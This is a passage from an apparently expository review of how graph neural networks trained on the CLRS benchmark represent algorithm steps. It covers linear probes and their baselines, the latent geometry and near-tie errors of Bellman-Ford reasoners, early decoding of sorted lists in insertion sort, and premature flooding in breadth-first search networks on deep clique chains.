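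They propose reversing the regression to predict the hidden state from the variables, which measures how much of the state's variation the variables account for. With 1,024 units, two trained versions of the simulated network both had a perfect forward score, but their reverse scores were 0.99 and 0.78, depending on whether training had penalised large weights. A random network's reverse score levelled off near 0.2. For the vision model, the reverse score was 0.18 after training and 0.02 before. They also recommend checking whether the variables account for the state's main directions of variation, and whether a probe fitted under one condition works under another. A natural version of the last check on CLRS is to fit the probe on 16-node graphs and test it on 64-node graphs.

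A low reverse score would not show that a reasoner ignores a variable, because these measures describe how prominent a variable is in the state rather than whether the reasoner uses it. A single yes-or-no value may take up very little of a state with 128 entries and still determine what the reasoner does next.

Failure is just as hard to interpret, because the probe may have been trained to decode the wrong version of the variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. In a reasoner, a probe for Prim's key might fail if the network stores only the ranking of the waiting nodes. The survey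 also lists variables that networks store in curved forms, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, variable and dataset. A claim based on a CLRS probe would also have to specify the step and the graph size.

### Probes on graph networks so far

Researchers have mostly probed graph networks for properties of a whole graph rather than for the steps of an algorithm. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, trained networks to distinguish graphs with both a 3×3 grid and a small house shape from graphs with only one of them. Counting squares (cycles of four nodes) solves this task, because a grid has four, a house has one, and the rest of the graph has none. Across layers and architectures, linear probes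 decoded the number of squares better than the other properties.

That is consistent with the networks counting squares, but a network that stored only its final answer would also score well. If half of the graphs contain both shapes and the rest divide evenly between grids and houses, predicting the number of squares from the correct class alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.58. Only a score above that is evidence of counting. The same problem arises in CLRS whenever an intermediate variable correlates with the final output.

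In a second experiment, on toxic and non-toxic molecules, the probes recovered the average number of bonds per atom with an $R^2$ of 0.81 and the graph's spectral radius, a measure of its overall connectivity, with an $R^2$ of 0.74. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues argue that properties that are easy to predict from the states are likely to be relevant to the network's task. The untrained network of A S and colleagues is a counterexample, because its states predicted chemical properties just as well even though the network had no task. The number of bonds is especially weak evidence of relevance, because a network that sums messages from neighbouring atoms can register it with random weights.

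No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure, with all of these baselines, to reasoners trained on CLRS. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) notes that comparatively little work has examined whether a reasoner's intermediate computation follows the reference algorithm. The closest set of interpretability tools for these networks, *MINAR* (2026), looks for circuits instead of fitting probes. The evidence on reasoners therefore comes from studies that each made only some of these comparisons.

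## Bellman-Ford: the geometry of the hidden states and the errors they reveal

Hidden states can also be studied without a probe, by plotting how they change during a run and checking whether the changes follow the algorithm. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) did this for networks trained on Bellman-Ford. They also analysed the networks' mistakes, which give better evidence than the plots do about whether the networks execute the algorithm.

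### A processor whose only nonlinearity is the maximum

They mainly studied a simplified version of the pointer graph network (PGN), the CLRS baseline that does not connect all nodes. They removed all its ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, and called the result LinearPGN. Its messages and readout are linear, and the only nonlinear operation left is the maximum that merges the messages at each node.

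Bellman-Ford needs nothing more, because a network can find the shortest candidate route by taking the maximum of the negated distances:

$$d_v^{(t+1)} = -\max_u\left(-d_u^{(t)} - w_{uv}\right)$$

Every operation except the maximum is linear. The maximum also takes the node's old distance into account if every node sends itself a message with weight 0.

This formula is correct for distances of any size, so a LinearPGN that had learned it would also work on paths longer than those in its training set.

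### Plotting a run

Mirjanić and colleagues stored the 128-entry hidden state of every node after every step, using only graphs whose runs take the same number of steps, *T*. For each graph and step, they pooled the nodes' hidden states into one vector by taking the largest value of each entry. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, in two ways. The step-wise version treats each step of a run as a point with 128 coordinates, while the trajectory-wise version treats the whole run as a single point with 128 × *T* coordinates.

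On random graphs, the top three directions held 96.4% of the variance step-wise and 63.5% trajectory-wise. If the states were spread evenly over all 128 dimensions, three directions would hold only 2.3%. An untrained LinearPGN would be a more demanding baseline, because its states also start at zero and could all move away in similar directions.

A high step-wise percentage mainly shows that all runs follow a similar path over time, because the pooled states move much further between steps than they differ between graphs. A probe could probably read the step number from such a path, but this gives little evidence about whether it could read any node's distance.

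Pooling also discards which node holds which value, so the plots cannot show whether a node has the right parent. The percentages depend on the choice of pooling as well as on the network. Taking the minimum over nodes gave nearly the same percentages as the maximum, but taking the average raised the trajectory-wise share from 63.5% to 94%. Mirjanić and colleagues see no qualitative difference between the resulting plots.

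### Changing the weights without changing the execution

A more specific test uses graphs with different weights on which Bellman-Ford makes the same choices. For example, multiplying all weights by the same positive number λ multiplies every distance by λ and keeps every parent the same at every step. Adding a constant to all weights can change the parents, because it adds more to paths with more edges. In the four-node example, adding 2 to each weight makes the direct route to b (length 6) shorter than the detour through a (length 7), so b's parent becomes s again.

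Mirjanić and colleagues scaled the edge weights of one random graph by values of λ between ½ and 1. They avoided larger values because these could push weights beyond the training range, and very small ones because the network's input uses a weight of 0 to mean "no edge". The pooled states at each step formed a one-dimensional curve, as expected when only one number varies.

The curve wasn't straight, which is slightly surprising in a network with so little nonlinearity. LinearPGN's states should change linearly with λ as long as each maximum selects the same input. The bend could come from the pooling, from the predicted parents fed back as probabilities, or from changes in which message is largest that don't change the algorithm's choice. The plot does not show which of these causes the bend.

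The other transformation comes from Johnson's algorithm, which uses it to remove negative weights. It assigns an arbitrary number *h*, called a potential, to each node and changes the weights to

$$\hat w(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Along any path from the source *s* to a node *u*, the potentials of the nodes in between cancel. Every route to *u* therefore changes by the same amount, and the distances at each step become

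$$\hat d(u) = d(u) + h(s) - h(u)$$

All comparisons give the same results as before. In the four-node example, if b has potential 1 and the other nodes have potential 0, the direct route to b has length 3 instead of 4 and the detour has length 2 instead of 3, so b still switches from s to a in round 2. The edge from b to c now has weight 4, so c's distance is still 7 in that round and 6 in the next.

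To keep the new weights between 0 and 1, Mirjanić and colleagues drew the original weights from the interval (*c*, 1 − *c*) and the potentials from (0, *c*). They report the same results for *c* = ¼ and *c* = ½, although at *c* = ½ the interval for the original weights is a single point.

Mirjanić and colleagues produced many reweighted versions of each of eight random graphs. In the step-wise plot, the versions of each graph formed a clearly separate cluster. The researchers conclude that the model groups together graphs that have the same execution.

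The clusters are consistent with hidden states that encode the algorithm's execution. But the versions of a graph also have the same edges and related weights, so their states might be close together even in a network that ignored the algorithm's choices. A useful control would change one graph's weights by similar amounts, but in a way that alters the parents Bellman-Ford selects. If those versions clustered just as tightly, the clusters would reflect the shared input.

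### Pushing the states along the cluster directions

Within a cluster, the states varied mostly along one direction. Because the graphs in a cluster all have the same execution, Mirjanić and colleagues asked whether moving a state in this direction would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. They collected the main directions of several hundred clusters at each step. During test runs, they altered the hidden states along the nearest cluster's direction or, as a control, along the average of all the directions.

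Without any change, the network's accuracy was 93.58%. Noise along a random direction left it almost the same, at 93.17%. The other changes did more damage:

| Change to the hidden states | Nearest cluster's direction | Average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise along the direction | 88.55% | 90.60% |
| Direction removed | 63.46% | 5.20% |
| Everything except the direction removed | 71.74% | 26.07% |

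The effect of directional noise is uncertain, because it is about five points and the standard deviations range from three to six. Removing the directions has effects much larger than the standard deviations, which indicates that these directions are relevant to the computation.

A network that executed Bellman-Ford faithfully should show the same damage, because reweighting preserves the algorithm's choices only when the distances and edge weights change together. In the reweighted four-node graph, b's distance is 1 lower and the edge from b to c is 1 longer. Lowering b's stored distance without changing the edges would make every route through b look shorter than it is. The result therefore fits a network that stores distances along these directions, but it would also fit many other networks.

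The control column shows that removing the average direction did far more harm than removing the nearest cluster's own direction, so the harm doesn't depend on finding the right cluster. Perhaps the average direction captures information needed in every state, such as how far the run has progressed.

The network still reached an accuracy of 71.74% with only one direction out of 128. Bellman-Ford needs only one distance per node, so one number could carry much of the necessary information. Feeding predicted hints back into the network may also have helped, because it gives the network a second way to pass distances and parents to the next step.

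### What happens at the end of a run

The pooled states changed a lot in the first few steps and then converged towards a common end state, which Mirjanić and colleagues call an attractor. Bellman-Ford also stops changing once all distances are final, but those distances are different for every graph. A common end state in the pooled plots can therefore show that a run has finished, but not that its distances are right.

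To test how closely the network's timing matched the algorithm's, they forced it to run for fewer or more steps than Bellman-Ford needs. Stopping early severely reduced accuracy, which they interpret as evidence that the network handles each new node at the same step as the algorithm. The architecture explains part of this drop, because messages that travel only along edges carry information about the source at most one hop per round.

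Running for too long also reduced accuracy, though by less. This result is more informative because the architecture doesn't force it and extra rounds never harm the real algorithm. The attractor is slightly unstable, so the network can move away from a correct answer.

Mirjanić and colleagues suggested that a reasoner could stop once its states barely change, instead of being given the true number of steps. Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, built reasoners on a related idea, using a numerical solver to search for states that another round of the processor would leave almost unchanged. They trained these networks without hints or step counts. On Bellman-Ford with 64 nodes, the networks reached 96.78%, compared with 97.06% for a conventional reasoner given the correct number of steps.

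Georgiev and colleagues point out that the solver's steps need not correspond to the algorithm's rounds. The model can therefore reach a stable end state and give good final answers without matching the algorithm step by step. In their first experiments, repeating the processor until it converged took more rounds than the algorithm.

### Comparison with faulty versions of the algorithm

A network might produce mostly correct answers by running a simplified Bellman-Ford. Mirjanić and colleagues wrote three faulty versions and compared their final answers with LinearPGN's. Greedy-Ford compares only the weights of single edges instead of whole distances, much as Prim's algorithm does. Decay-Ford multiplies distances by a constant, as a network with a few slightly wrong parameters might. Noisy-Ford adds a little noise to the distances.

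LinearPGN agreed with the correct algorithm more than with any faulty version. Its answers were also close to those of Decay-Ford and Noisy-Ford, but not to those of Greedy-Ford. This is good evidence against the greedy shortcut, but weaker evidence against the other two faults, since small distortions leave most nodes' parents unchanged. Measuring agreement only on the nodes where a faulty version goes wrong would be a better test.

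Nor can final answers distinguish Bellman-Ford from Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the same shortest paths on these graphs.

### Right parents that turn wrong

The intermediate predictions showed that more than 7% of all nodes had the right parent at an earlier step but ended with a wrong one. Only about 1% never had the right parent.

Bellman-Ford can change a correct output before it finishes, although Mirjanić and colleagues write that it never does. A node may receive its final parent while that parent's distance is still too long, switch to a rival route, and return once the parent's distance has fallen. But the algorithm never abandons a correct parent and finishes with a wrong one, because a node's parent is fixed once the node has its true shortest distance.

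Some of the 7% may also have been right by coincidence, with the correct parent but not yet the correct distance. A step-by-step example from Triplet-GMPNN, the stronger processor of Ibarz and colleagues, shows that coincidence isn't the whole explanation. After four steps on a ten-node graph, the algorithm had reached all but one node, and every node it had reached had the right parent. In the fifth step, three of these nodes switched to wrong parents. The predicted lengths of the competing routes were 1.69 and 1.60 for one node, 1.41 and 1.45 for another, and 1.79 and 1.71 for the third.

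All the Bellman-Ford errors that Mirjanić and colleagues observed involved near-ties of this kind. A plausible mechanism is that the network redoes every comparison at each step, using slightly inexact distances. Bellman-Ford changes a node's parent only when it finds a strictly shorter route, so a settled node keeps its parent, but in the network each additional round could flip a close comparison. This would also explain why running the network for too long does harm, and why accuracy was lower on graphs that need more steps.

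A probe could easily miss this fault. In the example, the parents match the trace exactly at step four, and most still match at step five. Accuracy averaged over nodes and steps would be high, even though the network lacks the property that keeps the algorithm's answers correct.

### Distances beyond the training range

LinearPGN also failed on long paths. Mirjanić and colleagues reported that when they lowered the probability of an edge from 0.5 to 0.25, the average distance between nodes rose from 0.15 to 1.1 and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Errors became steadily more common as the predicted distance rose from 0.75 to 1.5, and every prediction above 1.5 was wrong.

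A large predicted distance may itself result from choosing a wrong parent, so these figures don't prove that long distances cause the errors. A further experiment gives much stronger evidence, because scaling down all the weights of the sparse graphs restored the accuracy to its earlier level. Scaling shrinks the distances without changing the edges or the correct parents.

Rescaling the graph doesn't change the problem for Bellman-Ford, but it did for LinearPGN, so the tidy curve for λ between ½ and 1 doesn't mean that the network had learned the scaling rule in general. A lack of expressive power can't explain the failure, because the formula with the negated maximum handles any distance. Training had found weights that approximate the algorithm within the range of distances in the training data.

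The fault might lie partly outside the processor. Mirjanić and colleagues assumed that the processor learns most of the algorithm and left the encoder and decoder for later work. Huang and colleagues note that the usual training loss doesn't show whether a weak result comes from the processor or from an encoder that passes on too little information.

Message passing itself doesn't impose this limit. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) analyses networks that take the minimum of incoming messages and proves that suitable weights approximate a Bellman-Ford step. In the proof, the inputs to the message function's ReLUs are always positive, so those ReLUs can be removed, as in LinearPGN. According to *MINAR*, which traces a Bellman-Ford circuit to individual neurons, the 2025 paper showed that training such a network on a small, carefully chosen dataset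 with a penalty on non-zero weights forces it to implement the algorithm.

### Two attempted repairs

Mirjanić and colleagues attributed the errors on near-ties to the maximum. During training, the maximum passes the error signal back only through the winning message. If two routes are almost equally long and the wrong one wins, the network gets no signal about the other. They replaced the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values:

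$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(m_{ji}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(m_{ki}/\tau)}\; m_{ji}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the result favours larger values. Near zero, the result approaches the maximum, and at very high temperatures it approaches the plain average. The paper used τ = 0.01. For long distances, it proposed processor decay, which multiplies the hidden states by 0.9 at every step to keep them in the range seen in training.

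With softmax, accuracy on the sparser graphs rose from 87% to 96.5%. The explanation remains open, because softmax was meant to fix near-ties but also removed most of the errors on graphs with long distances. Decay did not make errors at long distances less frequent, but it made them easier to anticipate, since almost all nodes with a predicted distance below 1 were right and almost all above 1.2 were wrong.

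The results on the full benchmark, with Triplet-GMPNN, are weaker than the abstract's "majority of algorithms" suggests. Softmax alone beat the unmodified network on 15 of the 30 tasks, decay alone on 10, and the two combined on 11. The modifications beat the unmodified network on a majority of tasks only if the best of the three is chosen for each task. The unmodified network had the highest score on 11 tasks, more than any of the three modifications and more than the 7.5 expected if all four versions were equally good.

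On Bellman-Ford, softmax made almost no difference to Triplet-GMPNN (98.80% against 98.68%). Decay lowered the average to 84.53%, with a standard deviation of 31.51. Four runs near 98.6% and one near 28% would produce roughly these figures.

Larger graphs also pose a problem for softmax, because its weights must spread out as the number of items grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, even for a task as simple as finding a maximum. Suppose that a message entry held the negated distance and the shortest route were 0.04 shorter than each rival. At a temperature of 0.01, the shortest route would get about 55 times the weight of any one rival, but 55 such rivals together would get about as much weight as it did.

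### The same geometry in a stronger network

Mirjanić and colleagues repeated their plots for Triplet-GMPNN. The pooled states looked much the same, with slightly more of the variance in the leading directions. The model also switched late between near-equal routes, but it handled large distances without the earlier errors and without modification. It scored over 97% on Bellman-Ford.

The failure on long distances is therefore a finding about LinearPGN, not about reasoners in general. The low-dimensional plots also cannot fully show what a network is able to compute, since two networks had nearly the same plots but only one could add up distances beyond those common in its training data.

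## Insertion sort: the answer can be decoded before the algorithm reaches it

LinearPGN's errors showed where it departed from Bellman-Ford. A network can also depart from an algorithm by having the right answer before the algorithm could have computed it. Konstantinos Mylonas and Thrasyvoulos Spyropoulos looked for this in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, before building their own network restricted to discrete states. They chose insertion sort, which produces the same output as any other sorting algorithm.

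### The trace of a five-element list

Insertion sort takes the elements from left to right and puts each one into its place among those already sorted. In the CLRS trace, the numbers stay at their nodes. Each node has a pointer to its predecessor, the element just before it in the current list, and the first element points to itself. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, which Veličković and colleagues use as their example, the pointers change as follows:

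| Element inserted | List afterwards | Predecessor of 5 | of 2 | of 4 | of 3 | of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Two more hints each mark one node. In this example, *i* marks the element just inserted and *j* marks the last element of the sorted part.

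Until the final step, insertion sort has not compared the 1 with anything. After step *t*, the first *t* + 1 elements are in order and the rest stand as they did in the input. If the list has *n* elements in random order, the average number of pointers that already have their final value is

$$1 + \frac{t(t+1)}{n}$$

The fraction counts the elements that are in the sorted part together with their final predecessor. The 1 accounts for the smallest element, once it is in the sorted part, and any element that already happens to be right after its final predecessor. With 16 elements, about 2 pointers are final after step 4 and about 8 after step 10. A network that follows insertion sort should show a similar curve.

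### Reading the answer early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the baseline from the official CLRS code on lists of 16 elements. They logged the output loss and the hint loss separately and measured the accuracy of one representative hint at each step. Then they ran the network on 64 lists and, without changing the run, applied the output decoder, which normally decodes only the last states, to the states after every step. They counted a solution as early if the decoder returned the fully sorted list before insertion sort would have finished.

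| Step | Lists decoded as fully sorted (of 64) | Elements insertion sort has put in order (of 16) | Average number of final pointers in the trace (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 52 | 11 | 7.9 |

Insertion sort itself finished at step 14 on 5 of the lists and at step 15 on the other 59. It can finish a step early only if the last element is already the largest, which should happen in about 4 of 64 lists.

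The counts understate how much of the answer was available early, because a list with even one wrong pointer isn't counted. If pointer errors were independent, sorting half of the lists perfectly would require about 96% pointer accuracy. The 5 lists sorted perfectly at step 2 would imply about 85% accuracy, but under 9% of the pointers in the trace have their final values at that step.

During training, the output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss oscillated and barely declined. The accuracy of the representative hint stayed low at every step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this pattern "rush-to-output" behaviour and interpret it as shortcut learning, in which training produces states that support the final answer as early as possible and the intermediate steps become a secondary constraint.

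### How a few rounds could be enough

The standard CLRS networks are fully connected, so they can compare all elements at once. The output requires only each element's predecessor in the final order, which is the largest of the smaller elements:

$$p_i = \max_{j\,:\,a_j < a_i} a_j$$

Suppose node *j* sends node *i* its value $a_j$ if $a_j$ is smaller than $a_i$, and a very low number otherwise. The largest message node *i* receives is then its predecessor's value. In the example, node 4 receives 2, 3 and 1, and a very low number from node 5, and keeps the 3. All nodes can do this in the same round, so in principle one round is enough for a list of any length.

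A transformer can also sort by counting. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, includes a program that does this. For each element, the compiled transformer counts how many others are smaller, which gives the element's position, and a second attention layer moves it there.

Training may also favour parallel methods. In *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) argue that sequential algorithms, such as Prim's, suit graph networks badly because at most about one node in *n* does useful work at each step and the network must leave the others unchanged. In their experiments, networks trained on a parallel sorting algorithm learned much faster and predicted better than networks trained on bubble sort.

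Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test whether their network ranks the elements in parallel, so this remains a possible explanation. The network has sorted half of its lists within four steps, which rules out odd-even transposition sort, the parallel algorithm that Engelmayer and colleagues used. That algorithm swaps only neighbouring elements, so at one round per step no element can move more than four places in four steps, and nearly all random lists of 16 contain elements that must move further.

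The one-round method doesn't fit the results perfectly either. It would sort every list at step 1, but the counts rise between steps 2 and 10. Near-ties could explain the delay. The benchmark draws its values at random between 0 and 1, and the closest two of 16 such values differ by 0.004 on average, so the network may need several rounds to separate them. Checking whether lists with larger gaps can be decoded earlier would test this.

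Small gaps between values do matter in transformers that sort. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 integers. All of them sorted perfectly at that length, but each had learned one of two mechanisms, depending on its initial weights. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list and the others sorted almost none. The networks that could sort without the second layer failed on longer lists and on 16 consecutive integers, where every gap is 1. Those that used both layers sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

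A model that departs from the reference algorithm isn't necessarily taking a shortcut that fails on larger inputs. In the more general mechanism, the first attention layer seems to narrow the range in which the second searches for the next number, which is nothing like insertion sort. Two layers don't always generalise better than one, though, since the one-layer solutions did better on the related task of finding a minimum.

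### What the decoder contributes

Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that decoding the answer early doesn't show which procedure produced it, and that the output decoder was never trained on intermediate states. The second problem also occurs in language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that applying a model's final decoder to its earlier layers systematically favours some words over others, and trained a small translation step for each layer to correct this.

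For sorting, such a mismatch is more likely to hide a correct solution than to produce one by chance. A random ordering of 16 elements is correct about once in 21 trillion attempts, so luck cannot explain even five sorted lists.

A more serious possibility is that the decoder does some of the sorting. It scores every pair of nodes, and the hidden states can easily contain the nodes' values because the encoder supplies the inputs at every step. A flexible enough scoring function could rise with the partner's value as long as that value is smaller than the node's own, and drop sharply otherwise. Picking the highest-scoring partner for each node would then sort the list without help from the processor.

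The sorting decoder used by Ibarz and colleagues also repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the score table until each sums to 1, which pushes the pointers towards a valid ordering. This could correct scores that would give two elements the same predecessor. Mylonas and Spyropoulos don't specify whether their baseline includes this procedure.

The rising counts suggest that the processor contributes a good deal, since a decoder using only the raw values should do about as well at step 2 as at step 10. Measuring the contribution would require the input-only and untrained baselines.

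### A tenth of the usual training

The loss curves cover 1,000 optimisation steps. Veličković et al. and Ibarz et al. both train for 10,000, with 32 examples per step. After a tenth of the usual training, it is hard to tell whether a network has settled into ignoring the hints or has not learned them yet.

The hints themselves suggest incomplete training, because simple rules can predict much of what they record. The marker *i* moves to the next element of the input at each step regardless of the numbers in the list, so predicting it takes no comparisons. The marker *j* moves only when the new element is the largest so far. An insertion changes at most three predecessor pointers, so copying the previous pointers would get at least 13 of 16 right. These rules work only while the previous hints are right, but a fully trained network should still have learned some of them, whichever way it sorts.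 The paper doesn't identify the representative hint, so it is unclear which of these rules the network missed.

The loss also gives little weight to any single hint, because it averages over all hints and steps. With three hints and 15 steps, one hint at one step counts for 1/45 as much as the output, so the output could plausibly improve first.

An earlier experiment, in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, used the full training length. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained reasoners on insertion sort for up to 10,000 training steps, stopping early if validation performance no longer improved. They tested the reasoners on 64 elements and, after each execution step, counted the pointers that already matched the network's own final answer. In a network trained without hints, almost all the pointers matched within the first few steps. Its sorting accuracy stayed at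 about 90% whether it ran for the number of steps insertion sort needs or the far larger number bubble sort needs.

The network trained with hints kept some of the sequential order, so reaching the output early is not inevitable when hints are part of the loss. But the network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, also trained with hints, behaved more like the hint-free one. The two experiments differ in list length and in what they count, so they don't prove that longer training would remove the effect. Repeating the early decoding at intervals up to 10,000 training steps would show whether it does.

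Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that even a network trained with hints struggled to connect its intermediate pointers with its final output, as if the hints were a separate task. This supports part of the rush-to-output reading for a network with the standard amount of training.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos provide strong evidence that by step 4, their network's states contained far more information about the final order than insertion sort had established. Their evidence is weaker on why this happened and how general it is. They examined one algorithm and one hint, and they don't report how many lists the network sorted at its last step or whether other training runs gave the same result.

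### The general test

The same reasoning applies to any algorithm with a recorded trace. If a network's state is faithful to the algorithm, later values should not be decodable from it before the algorithm reaches them. Early decoding is a version of the shifted-label test that takes its labels from the end of the run and uses the network's existing decoder.

"Too soon" needs a definition, because the inputs determine every later value. A powerful enough decoder could run the whole algorithm on the inputs and succeed at step 0. The fair baseline is a decoder of the same form, fitted to the inputs and the algorithm's true variables at step *t*. If a decoder fitted to the network's states at step *t* predicts later values better than this baseline, the network has computed ahead.

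Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a network can pass without having learned the algorithm. On breadth-first search, if messages travel only along the graph's edges, information about the source cannot arrive early even in an untrained network. Failing the test doesn't show that the algorithm's current variables are missing, since a state with 128 entries has room for both the final order and the current one. Mylonas and Spyropoulos checked the current variables only through the network's own hint decoder, so new probes for the current pointers might find them.

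Probing for intermediate values as well as final ones makes the test more informative. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B while it processed descriptions of objects whose state changed several times. If the model handled the changes one after another, earlier states should have been easiest to decode in earlier layers. They weren't, which suggests that the model processes the changes in parallel.

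The shape of the curve can also narrow down the alternatives. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied language models that track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Before probing, they worked out how many of the resulting orders should be decodable at each layer under different procedures. If a model applied the rearrangements one at a time, the number would grow linearly with depth. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger and larger groups, the number would grow exponentially. A fully parallel method would give perfect accuracy after a fixed number of layers. The models consistently used a form of the grouping method, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They confirmed this by replacing hidden states during runs.

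## Breadth-first search: fitting every recorded step and failing on deep graphs

The insertion-sort network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos predicted its hints poorly, so one could see it departing from the algorithm even on lists of the training size. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studied reasoners that reproduce every hint on every training graph but still fail on larger graphs. It used breadth-first search because the hint is just the set of nodes reached so far and a run takes as many steps as the graph is deep.

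Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that some of their networks follow the search exactly for a while, then mark nodes as reached long before the search gets to them. They call this a premature flood.

### The processor and the graphs

The training set has 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, drawn with the SALSA-CLRS generator of Minder and colleagues. Almost all of them (99%) are at most five hops deep, and none is deeper than eight. The search reaches only 156 of the 61,200 nodes later than step five, so the hints barely constrain the hidden state beyond that point.

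The processor updates each node's state with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that computes, for each entry of the state, how much of the old value to keep:

$$m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(W\left[h_i,\ \bar h_{N(i)},\ e^x_i,\ e^f_i,\ \bar e^f_{N(i)},\ \max_{j \in N(i)} e^f_j\right] + b\right), \qquad h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(m_i, h_i)$$

SiLU is a smooth activation function, and a bar means an average over the node's neighbours. The vector $e^x_i$ encodes two fixed inputs, whether node *i* is the source and its degree (number of neighbours) divided by eight. The vector $e^f_i$ encodes the reach mask, which records whether the network has already declared the node reached. At each step, a linear readout of $h_i$ determines whether the network declares the node reached. The updated mask is an input to the next step, and a node marked as reached stays marked.

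Taking the maximum over the neighbours' masks already applies the breadth-first search rule that a node is reached if any neighbour was. A node's degree is irrelevant to the algorithm, and SALSA-CLRS's own baselines don't receive it. But degree is a common input for graph networks, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi could change its value in controlled experiments.

For testing, they needed graphs that are both deep and dense, which the benchmark lacks. Its random graphs of 800 nodes average 15 neighbours per node but are only about four hops deep, while its triangulations of the same size are 17 hops deep with about seven neighbours per node. They therefore built chains of cliques, where each clique is a group of 16 nodes all connected to one another, and two random edges join it to the next clique. A chain of 64 cliques has 1,024 nodes and is 77 hops deep on average. For comparison, they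 also built mazes, which are sparse and up to about 400 hops deep.

### Measuring how far the search stays exact

The usual score, the share of nodes with the right parent, is a poor measure here. In the mazes, choosing each node's lowest-numbered neighbour gives the right parent about 54% of the time. The final reached set is no better, because the true search also eventually reaches every node.

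Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore measured timing. Let $\tau_i$ be the step at which the network first declares node *i* reached. The exact-timing radius is the largest distance up to which at least 95% of the nodes at every distance have the right timing:

$$R = \max\left\{ d \;:\; \frac{\#\{i : \mathrm{dist}(i)=d',\ \tau_i = d'\}}{\#\{i : \mathrm{dist}(i)=d'\}} \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for every } d' \le d \right\}$$

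A network with perfect timing up to 16 hops and wrong timing at 17 has a radius of 16, however large the graph is. If the radius stops growing as the chains get longer, the limit comes from the network rather than from the length of the chains.

They trained the processor 23 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Seventeen of the networks solved every graph in the two deepest sets of clique chains. The other six did not, although each reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. These six marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes in the longest chains as reached before the search had reached them, and marked none too late. All 23 networks solved the mazes, so depth alone does not cause the failure.

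The collapse is abrupt. On one graph, the network from seed 13 was exact until step 16, when it first marked some nodes as reached too early. By step 17 it had marked all 1,024 nodes as reached. The feedback probably speeds this up, because a node wrongly marked as reached enters the mask and then affects its neighbours as if it had been reached.

### Resetting the hidden state

The error could build up in the hidden state, or it could come from how the network responds to a dense neighbourhood in any single step. To find out which, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set all hidden states to zero every four steps during test runs and left the mask unchanged. This completely repaired five of the six networks. The sixth floods by step five, which leaves the resets almost no time to work. So in the five repaired networks, the flood depends on something that accumulates in the hidden state over more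 than four steps.

The resets also did not reduce any network's radius by even one hop on any test set, so none of the networks needs its hidden state as a memory for longer than four steps. The mask carries the progress of the search. The readout that produces the mask is itself a linear probe on the hidden state, and in these six networks it is never wrong on training graphs. Being able to decode the reached set from the hidden state therefore does not show that the network relies on that state to remember it, since erasing the state leaves the search intact.

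### The degree input

On chains of smaller cliques, with 4 or 8 nodes each, the six networks were exact to the last node, more than 80 hops away. They flooded only with cliques of 16. The cause could be the dense connections themselves or the input that encodes each node's degree. Replacing that input with a constant 1.0, equivalent to eight neighbours, separates the two explanations because it leaves the connections unchanged. The replacement repaired all six networks. Before the test, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi had given this outcome only a 30% chance and the density itself being responsible a 50% chance.

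The reverse test also worked. With the degree input set to 1.9 at every node of a maze, where the true value is about 0.25, all six networks flooded the maze.

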